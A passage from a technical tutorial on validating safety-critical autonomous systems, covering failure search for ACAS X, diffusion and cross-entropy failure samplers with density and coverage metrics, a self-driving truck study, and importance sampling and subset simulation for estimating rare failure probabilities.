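Fixing the starting situation, by contrast, can make a failure look more plausible than it is, because the search penalizes unlikely pilot commands but not an unlikely start. In one ACAS X failure, the aircraft begin in such an odd position that Lee and colleagues couldn't tell how they would have got there.

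The one-second time step may also hide failures, since two jets that meet head-on, each flying at 450 knots, cross the 1,000-foot-wide danger zone in about two-thirds of a second.

### What the developers learned

The most useful finding for the developers was a trade-off in the timing of advisories. ACAS X waits longer than TCAS before issuing an advisory, which helps it avoid unnecessary ones. In one set of about 293,000 encounters, it issued 52% fewer alerts. But the differential search showed that when aircraft climb or descend very fast, a late advisory may leave too little time to respond. Earlier advisories would prevent some of these near-collisions but would also interrupt more safe flights. Whether that is worthwhile depends on how common such encounters are, which can't be determined from a list of failures.

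Lee and colleagues judged that the failures unique to ACAS X were all rare in operation, and reported their findings to the development team. They say the results contributed to the certification case. RTCA, a US standards organisation for aviation, accepted ACAS X in September 2018. US and European regulators have since acted to permit its use in commercial airspace, according to FlightGlobal's *Collision-avoidance*.

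Lee and colleagues could not tell why any particular one of the 82 unsuccessful two-aircraft searches found no near-collision. There may be no sequence of pilot commands that leads to one from that starting situation, or 2,000 runs may have been too few to find it. But the tree search was still finding more near-collisions as its computing time increased, so a longer search would probably have found them in some of the 82.

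## Sampling many different failures

A search that works perfectly on the ten-step drift returns ten disturbances just above 1.5, but almost no failing run looks like that. The disturbances in a typical failing run average about 1.56, with a standard deviation of 0.95. In about 40% of failing runs, at least one disturbance is negative and pushes the sum away from failure.

A trajectory's squared length is the sum of its squared disturbances. It is 22.5 for the most likely failure and about 33 for a typical one. Pushing the plain sum of the disturbances past the threshold accounts for about 24 of the 33. The other 9 come from differences between steps, which don't affect that sum and so vary as much as in any other run. Fewer than one failing run in 1,700 lies within a distance of 1 of the most likely failure.

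This hardly matters in the drift example, where an engineer who sees the steady push understands the problem, but it matters a lot when a system can fail in several ways. Suppose the drift also fails if the sum drops below −16. About one failure in six would then be of this new kind. The most likely failure would still be ten disturbances of 1.5, so a tester who looked only at that one would not learn that the system can also fail when the sum is too low.

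### The failure distribution

The *failure distribution* is the disturbance model restricted to failing trajectories and rescaled so that its total probability is one:

$$p^{*}(x) = \frac{\mathbf{1}\{x \in F\}\; p(x)}{P_{\text{fail}}}.$$

Each sample from the failure distribution is a randomly chosen failure, so kinds of failure that are common in operation are also common among the samples. Another advantage over using the most likely failure is that the probability the distribution gives to any group of runs doesn't depend on the units or coordinates of the disturbances.

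A tester can sample this distribution exactly by running random simulations and keeping only the runs that fail, but each failure takes $1/P_{\text{fail}}$ runs on average. Delecki, Schlichting and colleagues (2024), in *Diffusion-Based Failure Sampling for Evaluating Safety-Critical Autonomous Systems*, did this for a simulated moon lander. They needed two billion runs, equivalent to 520 days on one processor core, to collect 1,000 failures.

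Faster samplers tend to miss some kinds of failure. A *mode* is a region where a distribution concentrates, like the upward and downward failures of the modified drift. *Mode collapse* means that a sampler keeps returning failures from only one or a few of the modes. AST is prone to it by design, because a search gets the highest average reward by producing its best failure every time. Rewarding dissimilar failures helps, but it also changes the search's objective.

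Markov chain Monte Carlo, the standard statistical tool for distributions that are hard to sample directly, can also get stuck on one kind of failure. It makes small changes to a failing trajectory and accepts or rejects each one so that, in the long run, the trajectories it visits follow the failure distribution. A chain moving in small steps from an upward failure to a downward one would have to pass through runs that don't fail, and it rejects those. *Model-based Validation as Probabilistic Inference* (2023) runs many chains from different starting trajectories, which works if some of them start near each failure mode. *Repulsive normalizing flow mixtures for adaptive importance sampling* (2026) combines several adaptive distributions with a broad one that keeps exploring.

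### The cross-entropy method

The *cross-entropy method* approaches failures in stages. It draws a batch of runs, keeps those closest to failure, fits a simple distribution (usually normal) to them, and draws the next batch from that distribution. It also weights the kept runs by how likely they are under the disturbance model, so that the fitted distribution approaches the failure distribution instead of just the most extreme runs.

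For the original drift, with 1,000 runs per round and the top tenth kept, the threshold for keeping a run rises to a sum of about 4 in the first round, 9 in the second, 14 in the third and 15 in the fourth. The fitted distribution then has a mean of 1.56 and a standard deviation of 0.95 for each disturbance, and about 58% of its runs fail. Random simulation would have had a 0.4% chance of producing even one failure in the same 4,000 runs.

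The fit is still imperfect. Its failing runs have an average sum of 17.6, compared with 15.6 for real failures, so a tester who relied on them would overestimate how severe failures are.

The method can break down when there are two failure modes. Suppose a drift above 15 or below −15 counts as a failure. The best fit with one independent normal distribution per step has a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 1.83, and only about 1% of its runs fail. Independent normals can make every disturbance larger, but they can't represent the requirement that all ten push in the same direction. A mixture of two normals could, provided the tester knows to use two and the fitting doesn't place both on the same side.

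### Diffusion-based failure sampling

A *diffusion model* is a neural network that can represent far more complicated distributions. Image generators use the same technique. During training, a program adds noise to each example in many small steps,

$$x^{(k)} = \sqrt{1-\eta_k}\; x^{(k-1)} + \sqrt{\eta_k}\;\varepsilon,$$

where $k$ counts the noising steps, $\eta_k$ sets how much noise each step adds and $\varepsilon$ is standard normal. After enough steps nothing but noise is left. The network learns to undo one step at a time, so it can start from pure noise and work back to a new example. Here an example is a whole disturbance trajectory.

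The difficulty is that training needs failures, and the tester has none. Delecki and colleagues get around this by letting the model produce its own training data:

1. Draw a batch of trajectories from the disturbance model, simulate each one and record its robustness, where lower means closer to failure.
2. Set a threshold so that a chosen fraction of the batch, such as the worst half, falls below it.
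3. Train the diffusion model on the trajectories together with their scores, so that it can generate a trajectory for a requested score.
4. Request new trajectories with scores spread evenly between the current threshold and failure, then simulate them to get their true scores.
5. Compute a stricter threshold from the new batch, add the batch to the stored data and retrain on the stored trajectories that score low enough.
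6. Repeat steps 4 and 5 until the threshold reaches failure, which means that at least the chosen fraction of new runs fail.

Requesting a score lets the model learn from near misses how disturbances relate to danger. On a small test problem, this cut training from eight rounds to four.

In the drift example, a perfect model conditioned on a sum of 15 would generate runs with a squared length of about 31.5. These sampled failures still contain ordinary noise, unlike the most likely failure.

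The loop uses the disturbance model only in the first step. In later rounds, the model being trained learns from its own output, which isn't weighted by likelihood. Real models are imperfect, and if one starts to overproduce one kind of failure, nothing in the algorithm corrects it, a weakness the cross-entropy method avoids. So experiments have to test whether the loop's output resembles the failure distribution.

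### Density and coverage

To answer it, Delecki and colleagues compared generated failures with true ones from random simulation, using two measures that Naeem, Oh and colleagues (2020), in *Reliable Fidelity and Diversity Metrics for Generative Models*, designed for image generators. Around each of $N$ true failures, draw a sphere $B_i$ that just reaches its $k$-th nearest true neighbour. The spheres are small where failures are common and large where they are rare. For $M$ generated failures $Y_1, \dots, Y_M$,

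$$\text{density} = \frac{1}{kM}\sum_{j=1}^{M}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\mathbf{1}\{Y_j \in B_i\}, \qquad \text{coverage} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\mathbf{1}\{\text{some } Y_j \in B_i\}.$$

Density, which here does not mean probability density, is high when generated failures are in regions where true failures are concentrated. Coverage is the share of true failures that have a generated failure nearby. A sampler that finds only the upward failures of the symmetric drift would have a density of about 1 and a coverage of about 0.5.

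An exact sampler has an expected density of 1. Its expected coverage is about $1 - 2^{-k}$ when both sets are large and equal in size. For $k = 5$ this is 0.97, so 0.97 is effectively a perfect score. Coverage rises with the number of generated failures, so scores are comparable only at equal sample sizes.

A sampler can score a high density without finding many different failures. If it returned the drift's most likely failure a thousand times, its density would be about 2, because that run lies in the middle of all the others, but its coverage would be about 1%. *A Unifying Information-theoretic Perspective on Evaluating Generative Models* (2024) also finds density unreliable as the number of samples grows.

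The table shows the results for the moon lander, with 400 disturbances per run, and for software that keeps an F-16 fighter jet from hitting the ground, with 1,200.

| System | Method | Runs that fail | Density | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lander | Diffusion | 67% | 0.65 | 0.88 |
| Lander | Cross-entropy, two normals | 0% | – | – |
| Lander | AST | 91% | 0.11 | 0.03 |
| F-16 | Diffusion | 69% | 0.89 | 0.98 |
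| F-16 | Cross-entropy, two normals | 42% | 0.74 | 0.34 |
| F-16 | AST | 41% | 0.16 | 0.002 |

On the lander, AST produced failures more often than the diffusion model but covered almost none of their variety. This is mode collapse, though AST was not designed for coverage. The 41% on the F-16 is an average over five trainings with a standard deviation of 49 percentage points, about what two trainings at 100% and three at 0% would give. On that problem, the diffusion model took 7.6 hours, AST 12.9 hours and the cross-entropy method 40 minutes.

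The diffusion model's disturbances for the lander fell into two groups. In each, a nearly constant error in the measured position and orientation made the craft drift off the landing pad. The disturbance model had only independent noise, so these failures are a more realistic version of the drift example.

### A car at an intersection

*Diffusion Models for Safety Validation of Autonomous Driving Systems* (Wang, Schlichting and colleagues, 2025) extended the method to varying starting situations. A simulated car crosses a four-way intersection while another vehicle arrives from one of four directions. The disturbances are errors in the other vehicle's measured position and velocity at 23 moments, for a total of 92 numbers. The diffusion model also receives the two vehicles' starting positions and velocities, so one model can generate failures for many starting situations.

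They trained a separate model for each direction and compared it with the cross-entropy method. To find the true failures, they ran about 770 million random simulations on a computer cluster over three weeks.

| Other vehicle comes from | True failure rate | Runs that fail: diffusion / cross-entropy | Density | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| South | 0.000145% | 21.3% / 0% | 0.90 / – | 0.80 / – |
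| West | 0.0022% | 0.94% / 0.69% | 0.87 / 0.77 | 0.43 / 0.24 |
| East | 0.0093% | 1.60% / 1.38% | 0.89 / 0.64 | 0.78 / 0.38 |
| North | 0.076% | 0.48% / 1.30% | 0.96 / 0.67 | 0.90 / 0.48 |

In the east, the density of 0.89 against 0.64 means that the cross-entropy method produced too many failures of kinds that rarely occur. In the south, it found no failures, while the diffusion model reached a coverage of 0.80. Part of what the diffusion model missed there was odd steering after the collision, which does little to explain how the collision happened.

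The gain over random simulation varies widely. In the south, the trained model's runs failed about 147,000 times as often as random ones. In the north, after 90 hours of training, they failed only six times as often, so random simulation might be the better choice there.

A follow-up paper, *Robust Planning for Autonomous Vehicles with Diffusion-Based Failure Samplers* (Wang, Schlichting and Kochenderfer, 2025), compressed each model from 1,000 denoising steps to one. Generating 1,000 samples then took 0.28 seconds instead of 25. In the north, the share of failing runs rose from 0.5% to 2.3%, which would look like an improvement on its own, but coverage fell from 0.90 to 0.20.

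Wang and colleagues had first tried one model for all four directions, but failures from the north soon dominated its training data and it missed the others. Even a perfect sampler would show something similar to this apparent mode collapse, because if the four directions are equally common, the north accounts for 87% of all collisions and the south for about one in 600. Sampling failures in proportion to their probability can therefore miss the rare kinds almost as often as searching for the single most likely failure. A tester who wants a catalogue of failures should divide the scenarios into groups first and sample each group separately.

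### A commercial self-driving truck

These systems are all simple or academic, but Warner and colleagues applied AST and diffusion-based sampling to the commercial driving software of Torc Robotics, a self-driving truck company. In the simulation, another vehicle cuts in front of the truck on a highway. At each step, the test program adds an error to the truck's estimate of that vehicle's position. The test program exchanges messages with the simulator and does not modify the driving software.

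The errors are normal with mean zero. For a vehicle $x$ metres away along the road and $y$ metres to the side, their standard deviations are

$$\sigma_x = 1 + 0.02x, \qquad \sigma_y = 0.2 + 0.00625y,$$

so a vehicle 50 metres ahead has a typical error of 2 metres in distance. In random simulation, the Intelligent Driver Model, the formula behind many academic tests, crashed in 40.1% of runs. The commercial software didn't crash in any of 2,000.

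The AST reward includes the usual log-density term. If a run has no collision, the reward also subtracts a fixed penalty plus a weight times the closest distance to another vehicle. Before the main experiment, Warner and colleagues varied one setting at a time, with 300 runs of training for each.

| Setting | Value | Runs with a collision | Average log-likelihood |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed penalty | 500 | 45% | −2,465 |
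| | 1,000 | 72% | −2,124 |
| | 5,000 | 55% | −3,951 |
| | 10,000 | 96% | −5,360 |
| Distance weight | 100 | 93% | −7,340 |
| | 1,000 | 96% | −5,360 |
| | 5,000 | 98% | −7,513 |

A larger penalty for missing a collision generally produced more collisions but less likely errors, as expected, since it gives finding a collision more weight relative to keeping errors plausible. The pattern is uneven, and some of the differences may be due to chance because no repeated trainings were reported. The learning rate, which sets how far each update moves the network, mattered even more: 96% of runs ended in a collision at two middle values, and 3% at a higher and a lower one. Smaller training batches raised both the collision rate and the likelihood of the errors. The main experiment used a penalty of 5,000, a distance weight of 1,000 and batches of 16.

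Each method then trained on 1,000 runs. These are the results afterwards:

| | Random simulation | AST | Diffusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Runs | 2,000 | 300 | 300 |
| Computing time | 26.2 hours | 5.5 hours | 3.9 hours |
| Runs with a collision | 0% | 94.6% | 3.1% |
| Average log-likelihood of collisions | – | −2,870 | −1,491 |
| Average squared impact speed | – | 165 | 115 |
| Computing cost per collision | – | $0.023 | $0.518 |

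The 94.6% and 3.1% rates reflect differences between the samplers, since the truck, scenario and noise model were the same throughout. Changing the learning rate alone moved AST from 3% to 96%. Only the random runs give direct evidence of how often the truck would crash under this noise model. The diffusion model's rate is probably low because it was trained on only two batches of 500 runs, whereas Delecki and colleagues used 50,000 to 100,000 runs on much simpler systems.

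These costs exclude training. If the cost of training is divided among the collisions found afterwards, each collision costs about 6 cents for AST and $2.24 for the diffusion model, which is still cheap. The diffusion figures are based on nine collisions, some of which no truck could have avoided.

Comparing the log-likelihoods is harder. Warner and colleagues describe the diffusion failures as about as likely as random runs, although the random totals cover more steps. AST and diffusion runs may also end at different steps. In addition, the noise model narrows as the other vehicle gets closer, so even a run without errors has a log-likelihood that depends on where the vehicles were.

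The gap of almost 1,400 between the two samplers is probably too large for these effects to explain completely. If so, it counts against AST, because a search for the most likely failure should find runs more likely than typical failures, as in the drift, and this one found runs far less likely. Warner and colleagues report that AST's errors first pushed the other vehicle's perceived position to the right for no useful reason, then caused the collision by pushing it left. They attribute this to the search maximising its reward, but an unnecessary push lowers the reward when the noise is centred on zero, so incomplete training seems a better explanation.

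The push to the left, which is the useful part, is a lasting error. The noise model treats errors as independent, so the failure may be much more plausible than its log-likelihood implies.

Warner and colleagues applied *principal component analysis* to 300 AST failures to make them useful to engineers. This method finds a few patterns whose weighted sums reproduce as much of the variation between trajectories as possible. The patterns were strongest just before the collision, which shows when the errors mattered most. Sideways errors were similar across failures, but errors along the road varied more, and three patterns explained only 40% of their variation.

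A clustering algorithm then sorted the patterns into three groups, and reversing the analysis gave a typical error sequence for each group. Replaying these sequences caused collisions in every scenario tested. The trained AST search also worked at other cut-in distances, causing a collision in all 200 runs when the distance was 5 metres shorter or longer.

Three replayable error sequences are more useful to an engineer than 300 separate crashes. But the failures came from the sampler that Warner and colleagues describe as susceptible to mode collapse, so the groups may be variants of one failure. K-means, the clustering algorithm, also divides any data into as many groups as the user requests. The nine diffusion failures were too few to group, and there were no true failures to compare them against, so nobody could compute their coverage. The lander results make it plausible that the diffusion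 failures are more diverse, but the truck study doesn't measure this.

### Exponential tilting

Diffusion-based sampling retrains its model for each new failure event. Khandait, Biswas and colleagues (2026), in *Diffusion-Guided Search via Exponential Tilting (DIFFTILT)*, train a diffusion model once on ordinary runs and then bias its output towards failure. If $p$ is the original distribution and $S$ a score that is higher for more dangerous runs, the tilted distribution is

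$$p_\beta(x) = \frac{p(x)\, e^{\beta S(x)}}{Z(\beta)},$$

where $Z(\beta)$ makes the total probability one and $\beta$ sets the strength of the bias.

In the drift, suppose the score is the sum of the disturbances. Tilting then shifts each disturbance's mean from 0 to $\beta$ but leaves its standard deviation at 1, so the runs keep their ordinary noise. With $\beta = 1.5$, half of all runs fail. With $\beta = 3$, nearly every run fails, but the average sum is 30, twice the sum needed for a failure. A failure rate near 100% can therefore mean that $\beta$ is too large.

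Among all distributions with the same average score, the tilted distribution $p_\beta$ is the closest to the original distribution $p$, as measured by Kullback–Leibler divergence. A candidate distribution $r(x)p(x)$ has a divergence from $p$ equal to the average of $r \log r$ under $p$. Minimising this average while holding the total probability and the average score fixed gives $\log r = \beta S + \text{constant}$, which is the tilt.

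Tilting produces more failures exactly when the average of $e^{\beta S}$ is higher among failing runs than among the rest. A score that tends to rank failures above other runs guarantees this. Khandait and colleagues also show that the share of failures approaches 100% as $\beta$ grows if every failure outscores every other run by a fixed margin. The drift doesn't meet that condition, since sums of 14.999 and 15.001 score almost the same. Most systems with a continuous score won't meet it either, so the ranking result is more useful.

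In practice the score is a neural network that predicts robustness. The diffusion model generates each input together with a prediction of the system's response, so the program can compute how to make a candidate more dangerous without running the simulator. The program simulates one candidate per round and updates the score with the result. A candidate counts as a failure only if it fails in simulation, so a wrong prediction wastes a run but can't produce a false failure.

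Khandait and colleagues argue that tilting inputs and responses together beats methods that choose an input first and then wait for a rare response. But by their own analysis, tilting both gives the same distribution over inputs as tilting the inputs alone when the simulator is deterministic. The remaining advantage is practical, because the predicted response provides a direction for improvement and a black-box simulator doesn't.

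They compared DiffTilt with FReaK, the falsification tool that fits a simplified model of the system, in ten attempts per requirement.

- **Automatic transmission.** FReaK broke all ten requirements every time, in 1 to 9 simulations on average. DiffTilt never broke three of them. Two of the three concern gears, which leave the score flat here too.
- **Five cars in a row.** On the requirement that all neighbouring cars keep their distance, DiffTilt succeeded every time in 10 to 18 simulations, against 110.5 for FReaK. On another, it succeeded in at most 3 attempts out of 10, while FReaK always did.
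- **A tractor with a trailer.** Here the "failure" is reaching a parking position. DiffTilt succeeded in all attempts on all six layouts. FReaK did so on two and managed between 1 and 8 attempts on the others.

These counts favour DiffTilt in several ways. They leave out the 4,000 example runs used to train its diffusion model, and when trained on only 500, DiffTilt failed completely on two of the tractor layouts. Its averages for the cars cover only successful attempts, which were limited to 34 to 46 simulations, so they could not have approached FReaK's 110.5. In the tractor test, DiffTilt also used a more detailed score than FReaK can accept. Training the model once is mainly worthwhile for a tester with many requirements to check on the same system.

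DiffTilt stops at its first failure, so these experiments don't show whether it finds different kinds of failure. The theory suggests that a moderate tilt would preserve variety and a strong one would lose it. Khandait and colleagues also warn that a large $\beta$ magnifies errors in the learned model. They chose $\beta$ values from 10 to 100 after a rough trial.

### What these samplers require

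All of these samplers need to control the disturbances directly rather than through random seeds, since seeds have no order for a model to learn. They also need a graded score. If every harmless run scores the same, the "worst 30%" is chosen arbitrarily, and the threshold can't move until a run fails by chance.

The cross-entropy and diffusion samplers, like CMA-ES, need only a score for each complete run, so they work even when some of the state is hidden. The diffusion sampler doesn't need a formula for the disturbance model, as long as it can draw samples from it. The simulator doesn't have to be fully repeatable either. At the intersection, the other driver's behaviour varied at random, and Wang and colleagues defined their target so that each error sequence is weighted in proportion to its chance of causing a collision.

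The number of runs is the bigger constraint. Each random run of the truck simulation took about 47 seconds. At that rate, the 100,000 runs that Delecki and colleagues used on their harder problems would take about 55 days on one machine.

Measuring coverage requires a set of true failures, but a tester who can collect a thousand of them by random simulation has little need for a sampler. Testers therefore also need a way to look for mode collapse without that set. One check is to train the sampler several times from scratch. If the runs find different kinds of failure, each has missed some, but even runs that agree may all miss the same failures, especially when they learn from the same score.

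## Estimating the probability of failure

A guided search chooses the disturbances, so the share of its runs that fail is not the system's failure rate. *Discovery and Analysis of Rare High-Impact Failure Modes Using Adversarial RL-Informed Sampling* (Lipkis and Agogino, 2023) trained a search against ACAS sXu, the version of ACAS X for small drones. In 97% of the search's runs, two aircraft came within 50 feet horizontally and 15 feet vertically of each other. That figure measures how well the search works, and a worse search would have produced a lower figure for the same software.

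*Importance sampling* estimates the true failure rate from runs like these by correcting for how much more likely each run was in the test than under the disturbance model.

### Weighting the runs

Let $q(x)$ be the density of a trajectory under the *proposal*, the distribution from which the test draws its runs. Dividing and multiplying by $q(x)$ leaves the failure probability unchanged:

$$P_{\text{fail}} = \int_F p(x)\,dx = \int_F \frac{p(x)}{q(x)}\,q(x)\,dx.$$

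The second integral is an average over runs from the proposal, in which each failing run counts with *weight* $w(x) = p(x)/q(x)$. With $N$ runs, the estimate is

$$\hat{P} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} w(x_i)\,\mathbf{1}\{x_i \in F\}.$$

If the proposal makes a failing run a thousand times too common, that run counts as a thousandth of a failure. The units of the disturbances cancel in the ratio. The estimate is right on average as long as the proposal can produce every failing trajectory that the disturbance model can. Its variance is

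$$\frac{1}{N}\left(\int_F \frac{p(x)^2}{q(x)}\,dx - P_{\text{fail}}^2\right).$$

If the proposal is the failure distribution $p^*$, every run fails and every weight equals $P_{\text{fail}}$. The variance is then zero, so one run gives the exact answer. Nobody can use this proposal, because its density contains the unknown $P_{\text{fail}}$, but the methods below all try to approximate it. A diffusion sampler may come close, but evaluating the density of its samples takes a lot of computation.

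Importance sampling is also risky, because the integral grows wherever failing runs are plausible under $p$ but almost impossible under $q$. Owen (2018) warns in *Monte Carlo* that the method can make an intractable problem easy or give an estimate with infinite variance.

### The drift with a shifted proposal

The most likely failure of the drift has ten disturbances of 1.5, which suggests a proposal that shifts each disturbance's mean from 0 to 1.5 and keeps the standard deviation at 1. For a run with sum $S$, the weight is

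$$w = e^{11.25 - 1.5S}.$$

Half of the runs now fail. A run that barely exceeds 15 has a weight of $1.3 \times 10^{-5}$, and one that reaches 18 has a weight of $1.4 \times 10^{-7}$. The integral in the variance is $6.4\,P_{\text{fail}}^2$, so the relative error is $\sqrt{5.4/N}$. About 540 runs give a 10% error, compared with 95 million for plain Monte Carlo.

The spread of the proposal matters as much as its centre. A trained search usually draws its disturbances from a narrow distribution, and using that distribution as the proposal would make the estimate very inaccurate. If the standard deviation is below about 0.71, the estimate for the drift has infinite variance. With a mean of 1.63 and a standard deviation of 0.1, nearly every run fails, but an estimate from a thousand runs would typically be about a million times too low, because almost all of the true probability lies in failures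 whose disturbances are more scattered than those the search produces.

Lipkis and Agogino avoid this by taking only the centre from the search. At each step, their proposal distribution is the disturbance model centred on the value the search selects, mixed with a small share of the original model. They tested it on a simulated runway problem with a known failure probability of $4.02 \times 10^{-13}$. After 10 million samples, the estimate was $3.25 \times 10^{-13}$ with a standard error of $1.38 \times 10^{-13}$. Getting the order of magnitude right for so small a probability is impressive, but a relative standard error of 42% is poor for that many samples. If the test could shift every random quantity in that problem as neatly as in the drift, fewer than a thousand runs would bring the relative standard error to 10%.

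### A proposal that covers only one side

Suppose the drift also fails if the sum drops below −15. The true probability doubles to $2.1 \times 10^{-6}$, but the proposal that shifts every disturbance upwards produces a downward failure only about once in $10^{21}$ runs. The estimate from its 540 runs therefore remains about $1.05 \times 10^{-6}$, half the true value. The sample variance still indicates a 10% error, because it is calculated from the same upward failures.

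The estimate is still right on average, but only because a downward failure, if sampled, would have a weight of nearly $10^{15}$. Reaching a true error of 10% with this proposal would take about $7 \times 10^{22}$ runs, compared with 48 million for plain Monte Carlo. A proposal can make the rare event more frequent and still ruin the estimate, a problem that *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (2026) calls *under-coverage* in estimating the probability of rare outputs from language models.

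A tester who knows about both sides can easily fix this with a *mixture* that shifts half the runs up and half down. The number of runs needed for a 10% error is then only 540 again. Owen recommends one component for each known way of failing, and cites work on power grids that used about 5,000 components.

For unknown failures, Owen describes the *defensive mixture*, which draws a fixed share of runs from the original disturbance model. If that share is a tenth, no weight can exceed 10, so the variance is finite. But the mixture is slow to find the missing side. In the drift example, a mixture of 10% ordinary runs and 90% upward ones would produce a downward failure about once in 10 million runs. Reducing the error to 10% would take about 240 million runs, five times as many as with plain Monte Carlo.

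### Needless shifts over long runs

A proposal can also fail by changing disturbances that have nothing to do with the failure. Suppose a run has 100 irrelevant disturbances, one per step, and the proposal shifts the mean of each by 0.5. Each shift multiplies the mean squared weight by $e^{0.25}$, so together they multiply it by

$$e^{100 \times 0.25} = e^{25} \approx 7 \times 10^{10}.$$

The contribution of these disturbances to the weight still averages 1, but in a typical run it is $e^{-12.5}$, or about four millionths. The average depends on the roughly one run in 3.5 million whose log weight is five standard deviations above the typical value. A smaller sample will almost certainly give an estimate that is far too low, and its sample variance will look small too. Keeping the mean squared weight below 100 would require a shift under 0.22 per step.

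This is a practical problem when turning a search into a proposal distribution. In the truck study by Warner and colleagues, for example, the AST search first shifted the other vehicle's perceived position to the right, which served no useful purpose.

Owen estimates the probability that a software project of ten tasks, each of random length, takes more than 70 days when the average is 18. Making all ten tasks four times as long on average gave a useless result, in which one of 10,000 runs held 43% of the total weight. Owen then lengthened only the four tasks on the critical path, where any delay holds up the whole project. With 200,000 runs, this gave a probability of $3.2 \times 10^{-5}$ with an error of about 1%, and a variance about 1,200 times smaller than plain Monte Carlo's.

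### Effective sample size

The usual check for uneven weights is the *effective sample size*,

$$n_e = \frac{\left(\sum_i w_i\right)^2}{\sum_i w_i^2}.$$

The effective sample size equals the number of runs if all weights are equal and falls to 1 if one run has all the weight. In Owen's failed attempt, it was 4.9 for 10,000 runs.

For a failure probability, the sums in the effective sample size $n_e$ should include only the failing runs. The estimated relative error is then exactly $\sqrt{1/n_e - 1/N}$. In the drift example, 540 runs with the shifted proposal include about 270 failures, with an effective sample size of about 85. Harmless runs can have enormous weights, but they don't enter the estimate. If the tester included them in the sums, the effective sample size would typically be only one or two, and an excellent proposal would look worthless. For the same reason, the tester should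 divide the weighted sum by $N$ and not by the total weight, which is the default divisor in some software.

The formula's derivation treats the weights as fixed numbers unrelated to the outcomes, and Owen points out that they aren't. Elvira (2018) lists the approximations behind the formula and calls for better measures. The more serious limitation is that the formula describes only the runs the tester has drawn. It can show that a few runs dominate the estimate, but in the two-sided drift it still gives about 85 even though half the probability is missing.

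### The cross-entropy method

A real system doesn't come with a formula for the best shift. The cross-entropy method, described earlier as a sampler of failures, can fit a proposal instead. For normal proposals, copying the mean and variance of the failing runs gives the closest match to the failure distribution in Kullback–Leibler divergence. Each round updates the proposal in three steps:

1. Set a temporary failure threshold that a chosen share of the batch passes. Corso and colleagues give 1% to 20% as the usual range. If the threshold would go beyond the real one, use the real one.
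2. Weight each run that passes by $p(x)/q(x)$, using the proposal that produced it.
3. Set each disturbance's new mean to the weighted average of its values in those runs, and its new variance to their weighted variance.

Once the temporary threshold reaches the real one, a fresh batch from the final proposal gives the weighted estimate. On the one-sided drift, the proposal fitted after four rounds is about as efficient as the shift to 1.5, so a final batch of 1,000 gives an error of about 7%.

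A tester may want to average the estimates from all rounds instead of discarding the earlier ones. Giving more weight to rounds with a lower estimated variance is unsafe, because a round that missed the important failures has both a low estimate and a low estimated variance. Owen suggests weighting round $k$ by $\sqrt{k}$. Under reasonable assumptions about how fast the rounds improve, the resulting variance is at most one eighth higher than with the best weights.

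The method can easily find one failure region and miss another. Owen tested it with two standard normal variables, using ten rounds of 1,000 draws. The proposal distribution moved to the correct region when failure required both variables to exceed 6. When it was enough for either variable to exceed 6, the proposal moved towards only one of the two failure regions, and the estimate was about half the true probability.

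### Subset simulation

*Subset simulation*, which Corso and colleagues describe as multilevel splitting, doesn't need a formula for the proposal. It breaks the failure probability into a product of larger probabilities, each of which a modest number of runs can measure:

1. Draw $N$ runs from the disturbance model and rank them by miss distance.
2. Set a threshold that the best tenth pass, and record that fraction.
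3. Discard the other runs and copy the survivors until there are $N$ again.
4. Change each copy by a short random walk that would leave the disturbance model as it is, and reject any change that takes the run back across the threshold. For standard normal disturbances, one suitable change replaces $x$ with $0.8x + 0.6z$, where $z$ is a new standard normal draw.
5. Repeat from step 2 with the new runs until the threshold reaches failure, then multiply all the recorded fractions.

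In the drift, the thresholds are sums of about 4.1, 7.4, 9.8, 11.8 and 13.5, each of which a tenth of the runs pass. About 10.5% of the last group exceed 15, so the estimate is

$$0.1^5 \times 0.105 = 1.05 \times 10^{-6}.$$

If the random walk made the copies fully independent, reaching a 10% error would take about 5,400 runs at each of six stages, or about 32,000 in total. In practice the copies stay correlated, so the method needs more runs than this, but still far fewer than plain Monte Carlo. It also doesn't require guessing the shape of the failure distribution.

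The estimate depends on the miss distance. In the two-sided drift, a score based on the distance to the nearer threshold keeps runs on both sides. But if a kind of failure looks harmless until late in the run, all the runs that would have led to it may be discarded at an early stage, and the estimate then leaves it out.

*Efficient rare event estimation for multimodal and high-dimensional system reliability* (2025) combines gradual thresholds with a mixture of proposals. It reports accurate estimates for probabilities from $10^{-2}$ to $10^{-5}$, with the largest gains over variants of subset simulation and cross-entropy where failures are rarest. When each run is too slow for these methods, a tester can fit a fast *surrogate* model to a few runs and use it to choose the proposal. *Surrogate-Guided Adaptive Importance Sampling for Failure Probability Estimation* (2026) develops this approach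 for black boxes that are slow to run.

*Path sampling*, another gradual method, changes the disturbance model into the failure distribution by penalising the miss distance more and more heavily. It computes the logarithm of the failure probability from the average miss distance along the way. Lipkis and Agogino (2025), in *Failure Analysis of Autonomous Systems with RL-Guided MCMC Sampling*, adopted it because they found importance sampling too unstable. In their example, which is almost the same as the drift example, a drone fails if five standard normal changes in altitude add up to a drop of more than 15 metres, which has a probability of $9.9 \times 10^{-12}$.

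With the new method, 10 million runs gave an estimate of $8.6 \times 10^{-12}$, with a standard error of about a factor of 1.8 in either direction. Over 1,000 repeats, the estimated logarithm of the probability was too high by an average of 0.7 standard errors. Importance sampling with a shift of 3 per step would reach a 10% error in about 770 runs. The new method may still be worth the extra runs on systems where no simple shift works, but this example doesn't show that.

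### Estimating with seeds alone

Most of these methods can't run on a seed-action simulator. The cross-entropy method requires setting disturbance values and knowing their densities. Lipkis and Agogino found their failing altitude paths with a tree search over seeds, but their estimation stage adds random numbers directly to the disturbances. The runs from the tree search can't be weighted either, because the search usually picks the seed with the highest score. The other seeds then have no chance of selection, so $q$ is zero for runs that could also fail.

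Plain Monte Carlo works with seeds, and so does subset simulation if the random walk changes seeds instead of values. The test replaces one seed with a new random one, replays the run, and keeps the change if the run still passes the threshold. A new random seed gives a fresh draw from the disturbance model, so the test never needs a density. In the drift example, about three in ten changes are kept at the threshold of 13.5. Replacing all ten disturbances therefore takes roughly 30 replays, which brings the total to around a million runs for a 10% error, about a hundredth of the number plain Monte Carlo needs. The method requires exact replay and a miss distance.

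Importance sampling also works over seeds if the choice among them is random. At each step, the test tries $k$ new seeds and selects seed $j$ with known probability $\pi_j > 0$. Each step multiplies the run's weight by $1/(k\pi_j)$, so strongly favoring some seeds causes the same problem as needless shifts.

### Proposals that depend on the state

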